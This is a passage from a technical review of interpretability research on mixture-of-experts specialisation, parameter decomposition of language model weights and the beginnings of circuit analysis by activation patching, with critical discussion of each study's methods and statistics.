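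*Demons in the Detail* (2025), which Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite, found that models lost their specialisation when developers balanced the load within small groups of texts instead of large ones. The proof may explain why. If a small group is mostly legal text, its tokens share the features of legal text, so balancing within the group pushes the router to ignore those features, and the next group may push it to ignore others. In a large mixed group, legal text differs from the rest, so the router can still use the features of legal text.

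### The same problem in different words

If experts specialised in particular kinds of mathematics, two solutions to the same problem should use similar experts. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick took solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 mathematics competition questions and passed them through three MoE models. Within each model, differences in routing therefore came from differences between the texts. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80% of the selections, then compared these sets in pairs.

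Two writers' solutions to the same question shared only about 60% of their experts, about the same as one writer's solutions to two different questions. Repeated solutions by one writer to the same question overlapped far more. The writer therefore affected routing about as much as the question did. Differences between writers in style, length and notation could all contribute.

The 60% figure is not informative on its own, because the overlap expected by chance depends on how many experts are needed to cover 80% of the selections. If all experts were selected equally often, 80% of them would be needed, and two random sets of that size would overlap by 67%. If half were enough, random sets would overlap by 33%. The comparison between the conditions is sound either way, but it covers only mathematics, so it does not rule out differences between mathematics and law.

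Routing on a prompt was also a poor guide to routing in the response. Another model, Ling-mini, used almost the same experts to read paired prompts that differed in concept, style or requested language. When it wrote its responses, it continued to use similar experts for some pairs but very different ones for others. A study that records routing only on prompts will miss these differences.

### Do experts have simpler neurons?

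In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) reach a more favourable conclusion about specialisation. They first compared the neurons inside experts with those in dense layers across six MoE models and six dense models, using 58 concepts. The concepts included parts of speech, such as adverbs, and properties of text or code, such as being a LaTeX superscript or part of a loop.

For each concept they collected 5,000 tokens, half of them positive examples. They trained a sparse probe, a simple classifier that predicts the concept from only the k neurons whose average activation differs most between positive and negative examples (k here is unrelated to the number of experts selected). If one neuron in the layer is enough to predict the concept, that neuron comes close to representing it by itself.

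They scored the probes by F1, which combines the share of a probe's positive answers that are right with the share of true cases it finds, and has a maximum of 1. Probes that used one neuron often scored close to 1 on the MoE models and much lower on the dense models. The gap narrowed as the probes used more neurons. OLMoE scored higher than the dense OLMo-7B, which uses about seven times as many parameters per token. Mixtral, which selects a quarter of its experts, scored lower than Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects a sixteenth.

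But the comparison favours the MoE models. Herbst and colleagues trained a probe on each layer of a dense model and on every expert in every layer of an MoE model, then kept the best probe for each model. The reported score for Qwen3-30B-A3B, an MoE model, is therefore the best of 6,144 (one per expert), while the score for the dense Qwen3-4B is the best of 36 (one per layer).

Each expert's probe also used only the tokens that the router sent to that expert, so the test sets were small. If the tokens were spread evenly, an expert in Qwen3 would receive about 312 of the 5,000, and a quarter of those, 78, would be used for testing. If every probe in both models had a true accuracy of 80% and their errors were independent, the best of 6,144 probes would score about 95% on its 78 tokens by chance. The best of the dense model's 36 probes, with 1,250 test tokens each, would score about 82%. The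 paper describes only a division into training and test data, so Herbst and colleagues probably chose the best probes by the same test scores they report.

A second problem is that filtering can unbalance the examples. If the router sends an expert 95 positive examples for every 5 negative ones, a probe that always answers "yes" has an F1 of 0.97. Unless the researchers rebalanced the examples after filtering, a high score may be evidence only that the router had already separated the concept, and not evidence about the neurons.

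These problems also affect the trend with sparser routing. Mixtral has 256 experts and Qwen3 has 24 times as many, so the sparser model has more chances to produce a good score. Expert neurons could still be much less mixed than dense ones. A fairer test would draw equal numbers of candidate groups of neurons from each model and choose the best ones on separate data.

### Narrow tasks or unrelated features

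To describe whole experts, Herbst and colleagues then found the passages where an expert made its largest additions to the residual stream. A language model wrote a one-sentence label from 20 of these passages, and another language model used the label to separate 10 more of them from 10 that belonged to other experts. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8.

Many labels described a narrow task. One expert in OLMoE's last layer was active inside LaTeX formatting and promoted closing brackets. An expert in ERNIE-4.5 was active on words like "and" and promoted likely continuations, such as "alike" after "boots and the". Other labels described a narrow subject, such as Iranian provinces, counties and districts for an expert in Qwen3 and the rules of role-playing games for one in OLMoE. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts specialise in fine-grained tasks rather than in broad domains or simple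 token processing.

The labels were checked on new sentences written for 30 OLMoE experts. For example, in "We need to address the elephant in the room", one expert should, according to its label, be active on the second "the" and promote "room". On most of the new sentences, the tested expert's contribution to the expected word was among the eight largest in its layer.

OLMoE runs only eight experts per layer, so being in the top eight shows little more than that the router selected the expert. Herbst and colleagues also report that, on sentences written for other experts, the router did not select a given expert in 80% of cases. That is weak evidence by itself, because a randomly chosen expert would go unselected in 87.5% of cases. The support for the labels comes from the difference between the results on sentences written for an expert and on those written for other experts.

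RouterInterp proposes instead that an expert handles a collection of unrelated features. Lasy and colleagues used sparse autoencoders to find, for each expert, the 20 features that best predicted whether the router would choose it. A language model described each feature, and a clustering program sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 groups. The 20 features should all fall into one group if the expert covers a single domain, and would occupy about 16.6 groups if they were scattered at random over 50 groups of equal size. On average, an expert's features occupied 10.8 groups in the last layer of OLMoE and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b.

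An expert's features are thus more closely related than random ones but far too varied for a single domain. Exactly where they fall between 1 and 16.6 is uncertain, because groups of unequal size would lower the figure for random features, and a coarser grouping would lower every figure. The clearest examples of this variety do not depend on the count. One expert was active both on C and C++ preprocessor directives and on spices and herbs, and another on both medical conditions and electronic components.

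Lasy and colleagues offer two reasons why training might produce such combinations. Features that rarely occur together can share an expert with little interference, just as they can share neurons in superposition. Load balancing over small batches also spreads each subject over many experts, so every expert handles a little of every subject.

The features in RouterInterp are mostly narrower than the tasks in the study by Herbst and colleagues, and the two accounts divide the data differently. The word "and" might correspond to one feature in recipes and another in contracts. The clustering program could put these features in separate groups, even though an expert that completes phrases after "and" would do the same job in both contexts. A count of 11 groups is therefore compatible with a single task that cuts across topics. But it is hard to name a single task that covers both spices and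 preprocessor directives. Lasy and colleagues leave open whether an expert's tokens belong together because they need similar processing.

They also tested Herbst and colleagues' labelling method under stricter conditions, with 15 positive and 85 negative passages per expert. The positive passages included ordinary uses of the expert as well as its strongest ones, and the scoring model had to find a specific match in context. Answering "yes" for every passage scores 0.67 when half of the passages are positive but only 0.26 when 15% are, so the scores in the table cannot be compared directly with the earlier 0.8.

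| Explanation of the expert | gpt-oss-20b | OLMoE-1B-7B |
|---|---|---|
| always "yes" | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| list of its 100 most frequent tokens | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| label from its largest contributions | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| description built from 45 features | 0.49 | 0.60 |

In OLMoE, the labels based on an expert's largest contributions were barely better than answering "yes" every time, and 19% of them scored zero because they were too narrow. The task labels seem to describe the moments when an expert has its greatest effect, but they are poor predictors of when the router will use it. The descriptions built from 45 features do better partly because they can list many separate uses, but with a score of 0.49 they still produce many false alarms and missed cases.

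One of the failures that Herbst and colleagues analyse closely resembles what RouterInterp describes. An OLMoE expert was labelled as completing common abbreviations because 11 of its 20 sample passages contained "i.e.". In the other passages, it completed "Answers", "jungle" and "Nissen", as well as file paths and web addresses. If the passages share a task, it is finishing something that has just begun, which is much broader than the label.

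Herbst and colleagues also tried to settle the question without written labels. They sorted the vocabulary into between 10 and 5,000 clusters and measured how far the tokens each expert promoted departed from the average for its layer. In late layers the departure was greatest with 5,000 clusters, which they take as evidence that experts specialise in narrow tasks rather than broad domains. But the measure tends to rise with the number of clusters for any expert, because larger clusters average out differences between words. The result shows that late experts promote different words, but not, by itself, how narrow their tasks are.

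### Domains inside mixed experts

Zhou and colleagues suggest that domain specialisation exists but that the expert is the wrong unit in which to look for it. They score each neuron i inside expert e by how much it adds to the layer's output on text from a domain:

importance = √(Σ (pₑ aᵢ)²) × ‖wᵢ‖

The importance of neuron i in expert e is √(Σ(pₑaᵢ)²) × ‖wᵢ‖, where the sum runs over the tokens. For each token, pₑ is the router's weight for the expert (zero if the expert does not run) and aᵢ is the neuron's activation. ‖wᵢ‖ is the length of the neuron's outgoing weight vector. If pₑaᵢ is 0.6 on one token and 0.8 on another, and ‖wᵢ‖ is 0.5, the importance is √(0.36 + 0.64) × 0.5 = 0.5. A neuron with a large activation can therefore still score low if the router gives its expert little weight or its outgoing weights are small.

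They applied this to six models and nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. In each layer they selected the 6.25% of neurons with the highest scores for each group. Separate samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of their selected neurons, depending on the model. Samples from different groups shared 15% to 24%, compared with about 6% for random selections.

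Some of this overlap could reflect the router, since two mathematical samples that use the same experts will also tend to share neurons. Zhou and colleagues checked this by choosing neurons at random within each expert while keeping the number selected the same. In every model, the real overlap was on average 22 to 40 percentage points higher than the random overlap. So samples tend to share neurons within an expert as well as experts within a layer. The difference between same-group and cross-group overlap also largely persisted for token types that appear in every group, so vocabulary alone does not explain it.

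To see how domains are distributed over experts, they looked at the neurons selected for only one of the nine groups, which made up 28% to 40% of each set on average. They called an expert "enriched" for a domain if it held significantly more than the domain's usual share of these neurons. If 10% of all such neurons in a layer belonged to mathematics but 30% of those in one expert did, that expert would be enriched for mathematics by a factor of three. These are the results for each model:

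| Model | Experts enriched for a domain | Share of the domain's exclusive neurons they hold | Correlation of enrichment with routing | Extra share of routing from their own domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 16% | 83% | 0.67 | 26 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14% | 83% | 0.57 | 19 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13% | 83% | 0.57 | 21 points |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 18% | 83% | 0.65 | 20 points |
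| Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B | 23% | 66% | 0.37 | 4 points |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 17% | 72% | 0.64 | 14 points |

The enriched experts processed text from all the domains, but the router used them more for the domain whose neurons they held. This would explain why developers found different experts active in different fields while other researchers found no clean division of subjects among the experts.

The correlations somewhat overstate the link between what an expert contains and what the router sends it, because the importance score includes the router's weights and rises with every token the expert processes. When Zhou and colleagues corrected for how often each expert ran, the correlations remained positive in every model but fell to between 0.16 and 0.38, which indicates a weak to moderate link.

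Zhou and colleagues also used the scores to decide which neurons to delete. When they added up importance over all domains, removing a quarter of the neurons inside the experts preserved 91% to 98% of performance, and removing half preserved 61% to 88%. The results could depend heavily on the texts used for scoring. With half of its expert neurons removed, Qwen3 solved 4% of the problems in one programming test when the scores came from eleven domains, but 67% when they came from five domains that involve writing answers. The neurons for programming were evidently different enough from the rest that a general ranking could cause them to be deleted.

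### What changes during training

*OpenMoE* reported that routing settles early in pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Zhou and colleagues found that the neurons keep changing after that. They ranked the neurons in each layer by importance in successive saved versions of a model and correlated the rankings. A correlation of 1 means the order did not change. They also ranked whole experts by the total importance of their neurons.

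Between neighbouring saved versions of OLMoE, the median correlation was 0.94 for neurons and 0.99 for experts. For OpenMoE, it was 0.84 and 0.92. These small changes accumulated, so the neuron rankings in the first and last saved versions correlated at only 0.34 in OLMoE and 0.45 in OpenMoE. Neurons changed rank even in periods when no more than 5% of the routing moved between experts, and most of the change in those periods took place within experts. An expert can therefore keep changing while the routing is stable.

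Related texts tended to activate the same neurons much earlier in training. This pattern was clear after 20 billion tokens and persisted even as the ranking continued to change.

Post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, changed the rankings far less. The median correlation between neighbouring versions was above 0.99 in both OLMoE and Instella, another open model. Most of the change came in supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on example answers. The neuron correlation for that step was 0.97 in OLMoE and 0.85 in Instella. Later steps, which train on preferences between answers or on reasoning, left the rankings almost unchanged. The amount of training between neighbouring versions can vary widely, so these figures do not show whether the rankings changed faster before or during post-training.

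### Where the accounts conflict

Wang, Xu and colleagues claim that a few experts dominate every subject, while Zhou and colleagues found that experts favour particular domains. Both studies included OLMoE and Qwen3-30B-A3B, but the first mainly measured the last token of a multiple-choice question, and the second measured all the tokens in documents of several kinds. Both results can be true, because a model can use nearly the same experts across subjects when it is about to choose an answer and different ones while it processes the text. The second study's broader measurement is the better guide to how models handle ordinary text.

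The evidence for single-concept neurons also conflicts less than it seems to with the evidence for neurons that serve several domains, because one neuron can be both. Zhou and colleagues found that 60% to 72% of the neurons selected for one group of text were also selected for another. A neuron for capital letters would represent one concept and be useful in medicine, chat and code. Herbst and colleagues tested concepts of this kind, and such a neuron would pass their test.

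The disagreement is over whether one short description can cover what an expert does. The evidence favours Lasy and colleagues, at least for the two models they tested, because a task label based on an expert's peak activity describes little of its everyday use. An expert that receives eleven kinds of input could still apply one operation to all of them. To find out, a study would have to compare what the expert adds to the residual stream for each kind. Park and colleagues, whom Lasy and colleagues cite, found that experts become easier to interpret when a model has many more of them, which suggests that experts handle mixed inputs partly because there are too few experts for the features in the data.

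An expert is therefore a poor candidate for the recurring sub-network. Recurrence is clearer in sets of neurons that span several experts, but these sets overlap. Any two domains share at least twice as many neurons as expected by chance, and deleting all the neurons important for mathematics would also delete 15% to 24% of those important for medicine or code.

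## Splitting the weights into components used on few inputs

The sets of neurons that matter for different domains overlap, even when the sets span several experts. One possible reason is that designers chose to divide networks into neurons, experts and attention heads, and the small computations a network learns may not match those divisions. Parameter decomposition therefore splits the weights themselves, writing a network's full list of weights as a sum of components trained so that only a few matter for any one input.

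### Separate computations in shared weights

Two computations can use exactly the same weights and still be separable. Take a layer with two inputs and two units, whose four weights are the sum of components A and B:

| Weight | Total | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|---|
| input 1 to unit 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| input 2 to unit 1 | 1 | 2 | −1 |
| input 1 to unit 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| input 2 to unit 2 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

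For the input (1, 1), A produces (4, 2) and B produces (0, 0), because B's positive and negative weights cancel. For (1, −1), A produces (0, 0) and B produces (2, 2). If the layer only receives multiples of these two inputs, only one component affects the output for each input.

No choice of individual weights separates A from B. Deleting the weight of 3 changes both results, from (4, 2) to (1, 2) and from (2, 2) to (−1, 2). The weight of zero also takes part in both computations, because it is the sum of 1 in A and −1 in B. But each component is a list of four numbers, so it is a direction in the four-dimensional space of possible weights, and A and B are different directions.

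Each component is also a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind, which can be written as uvᵀ. It measures how far the input lies along the direction v and multiplies u by the result. For A, v is (1, 1) and u is (2, 1). Many other pairs of matrices add up to the same four weights, so picking out A and B also requires knowing which inputs the layer receives.

The separation is exact because the two reading directions are perpendicular. A layer has only as many perpendicular directions as it has inputs. A network can perform more computations than that, which is called computation in superposition, but they will interfere with each other somewhat. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) describes a theoretical construction that fits 64 rank-one circuits into layers of 21 units. Only one circuit is active at a time, so the input selects one of 64 small sub-networks.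 The circuits have to share units, and groups of eight begin or end at exactly the same ones. The construction shows that such packing is possible, but it doesn't show that trained language models do it.

### Components that add up to the network

In *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (January 2025), Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition. They argue that even if a model stores a fact, such as that the sky is blue, in units scattered over several layers, a single direction in weight space would still hold it. Changing the weights along that direction should change the output when the input requires that fact, and not otherwise.

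The components of a decomposition should add up to the original weights (faithfulness), the network should use few of them on any one input (minimality), and each should do as little as possible (simplicity). Training penalizes violations of each requirement. The faithfulness penalty is the mean squared difference between the original weights, θ, and the sum of the components, Σ P_c.

For minimality, the training program uses gradients to estimate how much each component influences the output. It adds up the k most influential components to get a reduced set of weights, κ(x), and compares the two outputs:

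L_minimality = D(f(x; θ), f(x; κ(x)))

D is a measure of the difference between outputs. The simplicity penalty applies to the selected components:

L_simplicity = Σ |λ|ᵖ, with p between 0 and 1

Here each λ is the strength of one read-and-write direction in a component's matrices. With p = 0.5, one direction of strength 4 adds 2 to the penalty, while four directions of strength 1 together add 4, so the penalty favours components with few directions.

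Braun and colleagues tested the method on three toy networks whose correct decomposition they knew, and it recovered the right components in each with a small error. In the first network, the superposition model of Elhage and colleagues, each component ended up with the weights for a single feature. Removing one of these components removes only that feature, whereas removing a unit damages several. The other two networks computed more nonlinear functions than they had units, and one of them spread these functions over several layers.

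The method was impractical for larger networks because each component is as big as the whole network. Splitting a model with 67 million parameters into 10,000 components would take 670 billion numbers. The researcher also has to choose k in advance, and gradient-based estimates of how much a component matters are often wrong.

### Causal importance

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dealt with these problems in June 2025. They split each weight matrix W separately into rank-one components:

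W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Describing a rank-one component of a 768 by 3,072 weight matrix takes 3,840 numbers, compared with about 2.4 million for the full matrix. A matrix can have more components than rows or columns, which allows for computations in superposition.

They replaced the fixed k with *causal importance*, a number g between 0 and 1 for each component on each input. Partly or completely removing a component should leave the output unchanged if g is 0, but the component has to stay if g is 1. Measuring g directly would take too many runs, so small auxiliary networks learn to predict it.

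Training checks the predictions by multiplying each component by a random mask:

m = g + (1 − g) r, with r drawn at random between 0 and 1

Auxiliary networks assign each component an importance g between 0 and 1, and the component's mask can take any value from g to 1, so a component with g = 1 always keeps its full strength. The masked network has to reproduce the original output. A further penalty, Σ gᵖ, pushes the importances down. Without it, the auxiliary networks could set every g to 1, and the masked network would always reproduce the output.

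The stochastic method recovered the known components in all the earlier toy models and in two harder ones. In November 2025, Christensen and Smith extended it to transformers in *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*. Their first model had two attention layers, and its task was to find an earlier copy of a marker token and repeat the token that had followed it. Five of its six matrices needed one component each, and the sixth, which carries the identity of the copied token, used 11.

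They then decomposed GPT-2 small for just two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". Together, the two sentences needed 96 components. Suppressing the components specific to an athlete's name made the correct sport much less likely and had far less effect on other examples. When they reversed the question and asked for the most famous athlete in golf, the model still answered "Tiger Woods".

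Two sentences exercise very little of what GPT-2 can do, so the count of 96 is not evidence that it uses few components in general. Christensen and Smith also warn that when a decomposition covers so little of a model, training can use the spare components to build a new way of producing the answers. They tried to prevent this by replacing only some of the matrices at a time.

### Why every combination has to be removable

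A decomposition can reproduce every output from a few components and still be useless as an explanation of the network. The 2026 paper by Bushnaq and colleagues gives an extreme example. Each training text gets its own component, which reproduces the network's output on that text by itself and is declared important for that text alone. One last component makes the total equal the original weights. Each text then needs exactly one component, but the components are only a lookup table, which anyone could build without examining how the network works.

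If components are irrelevant to a text, the output should be the same whether they are absent, half present or fully present, in any combination. The lookup table fails this test because leaving in some of the components invented for other texts changes the output.

The requirement also identifies important components that cancel each other out. If one component adds 3 to an output and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, so a test that removes all supposedly unneeded components together could classify both as unimportant. But removing either one alone changes the output, so the stricter test counts both as important.

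Finally, the requirement allows explanations of single inputs to combine into a general one. Let S₁ be the set of components needed for text x₁, and S₂ the set needed for x₂. The union of the two sets consists of everything x₁ needs plus some components that it does not need. If unneeded components never interfere, then

f(x₁; S₁) ≈ f(x₁; S₁ ∪ S₂) and f(x₂; S₂) ≈ f(x₂; S₁ ∪ S₂)

The combined set therefore works for both texts. By adding more texts, a researcher could in principle extend the explanation from one prediction to how the model closes brackets in general, and eventually to the whole model. Without the requirement, the explanation of x₁ might hold only when the components that explain x₂ are absent, so even correct explanations of single inputs would not combine into an explanation of the model.

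Random masks are a weak check because they mostly test typical combinations of components and can miss rare, harmful ones. When Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition with random masks alone, an optimiser could find combinations of supposedly unneeded components that made the output worse than random.

### The adversarial version

The version of April 2026, adversarial parameter decomposition, searches for harmful combinations throughout training. Its loss has five terms:

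L = β₁L_adversarial + β₂L_random + β₃L_importance + β₄L_frequency + β₅L_remainder

- *L_adversarial* is the difference between the original output and the masked output under the worst masks that the search has found, max D(f(x; W), f(x; W′(r))), where the maximum is over r.
- *L_random* is the same difference under random masks.
- *L_importance* is Σ gᵖ over all components, averaged over token positions.
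- *L_frequency* is Σ gᵖ log₂(1 + n_c), averaged in the same way, where n_c is roughly the number of positions in the batch that need component c.
- *L_remainder* is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.

Whatever the components fail to cover counts as a remainder with an importance of zero, so the masks can remove that too.

The frequency term makes training favour splitting a component that merges several circuits. In the 64-circuit construction, eight circuits that write to the same units have the matrices uv₁ᵀ, uv₂ᵀ and so on. Their sum is u(v₁ + … + v₈)ᵀ, which is still rank-one, so a single component can contain all eight. Since only one circuit is active at a time, L_importance is the same for the merged component as for eight separate ones. The frequency term is lower for the separate ones. If each circuit is needed at 100 positions,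 with an importance of 1, the merged component adds 800 × log₂ 801, or about 7,700, to the frequency total, while the eight separate components together add 800 × log₂ 101, or about 5,300.

### A small language model in 9,972 components

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters that they had trained on the Pile, a public text collection. They decomposed its 24 attention and feed-forward matrices, which hold about 28 million of the parameters, but not the vocabulary vectors. Of the 38,912 components available, 9,972 were still live after training, with an average importance above one in a million. The average token position needed 205 of these live components, or 2.1%.

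| Layer | Live components | Needed per position | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| first | 3,709 | 44.6 | 1.2% |
| second | 848 | 18.9 | 2.2% |
| third | 1,943 | 49.5 | 2.5% |
| fourth | 3,472 | 92.0 | 2.6% |
| total | 9,972 | 205.0 | 2.1% |

This comes to eight or nine components per matrix, and each matrix has up to 768 independent directions. The total number of live components is also smaller than the 18,432 directions of all 24 matrices combined, so it is not evidence that the model performs more computations than its matrices have dimensions. Some individual matrices might still perform more computations than they have dimensions.

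Many components are used on recognisable kinds of input. In the second layer's attention, one responds to the word "it" and another to conjunctions such as "and", "or" and "but". Others are used almost constantly, including one component of the query matrix that is needed at 96.7% of positions and one of the key matrix that is needed at 99.8%. Together, these two direct attention to the last few tokens in several of the layer's six heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query component, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply, while removing others made little difference.

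The removal experiment supports the idea that a computation can be spread across attention heads. All the query and key components in the layer also span several heads, but this is weaker evidence because the method lets components span heads by default.

A single rank-one component is too small to count as a sub-network that performs a whole task. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also wrote a program that merges components needed at the same positions. It looks for the grouping with the lowest value of

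Σ sᵢ (log₂ k + α rᵢ)

where k is the number of groups, sᵢ the number of positions that need group i, and rᵢ the number of components in it. Merging leaves fewer groups to list at each position, but a large group is wasteful where only part of it is needed. With 10,000 groups and α = 20, for instance, two equally common components would merge if they were needed together more than about 75% of the time. One of the groups that the program found combines components from the second and third layers that are both needed on opening angle brackets.

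The groups played little part in the analysis. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune α carefully, and they found most components interpretable individually. The program also works on one token position at a time, so it cannot join two halves of a computation when attention moves information between tokens. So far, the decomposition has produced many small components but has only begun to identify sub-networks.

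The number of components a prediction seems to need depends heavily on the test. In one text, an angle bracket opened before "u , v", and the model gave the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. A search that tested only removing all the unneeded components together kept 14 components, which predicted the bracket correctly but failed completely under adversarial masks. An adversarial search on the same text kept 162 components for predicting the bracket two tokens earlier, right after "u".

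The lenient test can also make an essential part look unnecessary. Removing the relevant attention output components in the second layer cut the bracket's probability to 0.015 in the original model and to 0.021 under adversarial masks. But when only the components classified as needed were kept, removing the same attention output components left the probability at almost 1.

### How much of the model the components preserve

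Keeping only the needed components makes the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Bushnaq and colleagues also expressed each error as the share of training compute after which the original model had reached the same level:

| Components kept | Prediction error | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| all components | 2.72 | 82% |
| needed components, plus random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 27% |
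| needed components only | 2.94 | 12% |
| only components with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

An increase in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the probability of the correct next token by about a fifth on average. The difference looks more severe when expressed as training compute because models improve slowly late in training. On this scale, even an increase of 0.01 is equivalent to losing 18% of the compute. The 205 components therefore reproduce much of the model's behaviour, but they leave out refinements that took most of its training to learn. Bushnaq and colleagues note that replacing a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder of 16 million entries reduced its performance to that of a model trained with 10% of the compute. They caution that this comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally well.

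The results under adversarial masks are worse. The longer the search for harmful masks runs, the further the output moves from the original, as measured by KL divergence:

| Search steps | Divergence from the original output |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Assigning the same probability to all 50,277 tokens in the vocabulary would give a divergence of at most 10.8, so some combinations of supposedly unneeded components leave the model far worse than uniform guessing. At least some of those components therefore matter under the strict definition.

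Bushnaq and colleagues argue that requiring complete robustness would be too strict. In a network that computes in superposition, each idle circuit adds a little noise to the output. Suppose 50 idle circuits each add 0.01 and another 50 each subtract 0.01. Their effects cancel, but an adversary that removes only the second 50 shifts the output by 0.5. Under this requirement, all 100 would count as important even though the network hardly uses them.

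Bushnaq and colleagues require the search to use the same masks for every text in a batch, to stop it from exploiting noise in this way, since noise differs from text to text. The divergences in the table come from searches under this restriction, with 128 texts at a time, so noise is a less convincing explanation for them. Bushnaq and colleagues want a more robust decomposition, and suggest that it should at least withstand the removals researchers would realistically make. They leave open whether theirs is robust enough for explanations to combine. The argument for combining explanations is sound, but this decomposition only partly meets the argument's main condition.

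### Can a search for sparse use confirm it?

Bushnaq and colleagues assume part of the sub-network picture, that a typical network does not use all its mechanisms on every input, and their importance penalty pushes down the number of needed components. A different penalty strength would give a different number, so the figure of 2.1% is not a direct measurement like the 93% of activations that are exactly zero in Nemotron. The 2.1% also depends on the number of live components, many of which are rarely needed.

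But the penalty cannot make every network look sparse without increasing the error, because the components have to add up to the real weights and the masked network keeps the original architecture. If the model needed most of its weights on every token, a count as low as 205 should produce a large error. The count and the error together are evidence that a small share of the weight directions is enough for a somewhat weaker version of the model.

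Bushnaq and colleagues report that training directly on the error with only the needed components in place makes it almost perfect without the decomposition capturing any more of the model's computation. They therefore left this error out of the training loss, which makes the figure of 2.94 more informative. The adversarial error is much harder to lower without capturing more of the computation, and it gives the least favourable results.

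The number of live components, those active at least once in a million tokens, provides some independent support because it does not simply reflect how many components the researchers supplied. When Bushnaq and colleagues varied the number available from half to four times the original, the adversarial decomposition still used between 6,500 and 7,000. By comparison, transcoders, which replace a feed-forward layer with a much wider and sparser substitute, used nearly all the entries available, however many there were.

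The components are much less stable. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition from different random starts and matched each component with its closest counterpart in another run. On a scale where 1 means the same direction, the average similarity was 0.52 for reading directions, 0.48 for writing directions and 0.28 for whole components. Components had a similarity of only 0.01 before training, so the similarity after training is far above chance, but a typical component still has no close counterpart in another run. Transcoders trained in the usual way scored higher, between 0.61 and 0.81.

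Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. In that case, there would be no single correct list of its sub-networks, even if each input needed only a few parts in every good decomposition.

Bushnaq and colleagues also tried editing the model through a single component, needed on the first character of an emoticon, such as a colon. They changed the component's writing direction so that the model would complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with the letter "o". The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. A standard fine-tuning method given 947 examples achieved a better balance between the intended change and the side effects. They chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few components devoted to them, so the experiment shows only that some components are fairly separable.

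### Larger models, looser requirements

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, adapted parameter decomposition to much larger models in September 2026. They start from the problem that many sets of components add up to the same matrix, and use the model's activations to choose among them. Their method learns a sparse code for the residual stream, much as a sparse autoencoder does, and pairs each entry in the code with one rank-one component. The component is on only when its entry is active:

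ŷ = Σ g_c (v_c · x) u_c

Here x is the matrix's input and g_c is 1 or 0. Training compares ŷ with the matrix's own output, y = Wx, instead of the output of the whole model:

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ‖R − R̂‖²

R is the residual stream, and R̂ is its reconstruction from the code. The target is the output of the matrix itself, so the training signal does not have to pass back through all the later layers.

Cao and colleagues decomposed one matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B, into 24,576 components for GPT-2 and 36,864 for each of the others. They also decomposed all 72 attention and feed-forward matrices of GPT-2 small together, into 442,368 components. Removing a single pair of query and key components from the weights of one attention head largely suppressed its usual attention pattern.

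To test whether components are interpretable, they gave a language model five passages, four on which a component was active and one that belonged to another component, and asked it to pick the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

| Model | Activation-grounded | Adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 68% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 62% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B | 57% | 22% |

Cao and colleagues also removed the components most closely linked to a chosen feature and measured how far the effect was confined to that feature. In Qwen3, the effect was 6.7 times as concentrated as when they removed the same number of components at random. With the adversarial method, it was no more concentrated than with random removal. They ran the adversarial method themselves, and Bushnaq and colleagues warn that several of its settings need extensive tuning for each new model. Its poor scores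 might partly reflect the settings, although adding the local training target improved the scores only slightly.

At this larger scale, the claim about sparse use is weaker because Cao and colleagues set the level of sparsity themselves. In these comparisons, they fixed the average number of active components at 32 per token, about 0.1% of those available. They also tested requiring the components to add up to the original weights and to remain removable in every combination, but dropped both requirements because the effects on their measures were mixed or negative. Without these requirements, training does less to prevent components from memorising narrow contexts, and explanations of single inputs may not combine. The results are good evidence that researchers can find interpretable and editable directions in the weights of a model with 8 billion parameters, but they do not show how few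 of those directions the model needs.

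## Testing sub-networks by removing parts

Circuit research looks for the smallest part of a network that can produce a given behaviour, such as ending a sentence with the right name, whereas parameter decomposition starts with the weights and works out which of them the network needs for each input. Circuit research relies on removing heads, feed-forward blocks and neurons, so it supplies most of the evidence on whether sub-networks can be separated.

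### From a behaviour to a circuit

Many studies use a behaviour called indirect object identification, in which a model given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" should continue with "Mary". Researchers treat the model as a graph whose nodes are usually attention heads and whole feed-forward blocks. An edge joins two nodes if the later one reads what the earlier one added to the residual stream. *Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) reports 156 such nodes and 32,491 edges in GPT-2 small, counting the three inputs of each attention head separately.

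Most methods build on activation patching, which Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, describe as three runs of the model:

1. The clean run processes the original sentence and saves every activation.
2. The corrupt run processes a version without the information that the behaviour depends on.
3. The patched run repeats one of these, but with one part's activation swapped for its value from the other run. Everything after that part proceeds normally.

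Replacing a part's value in the clean run with its value from the corrupt run tests whether the part is necessary, and the reverse swap tests whether the part is sufficient to restore the answer.

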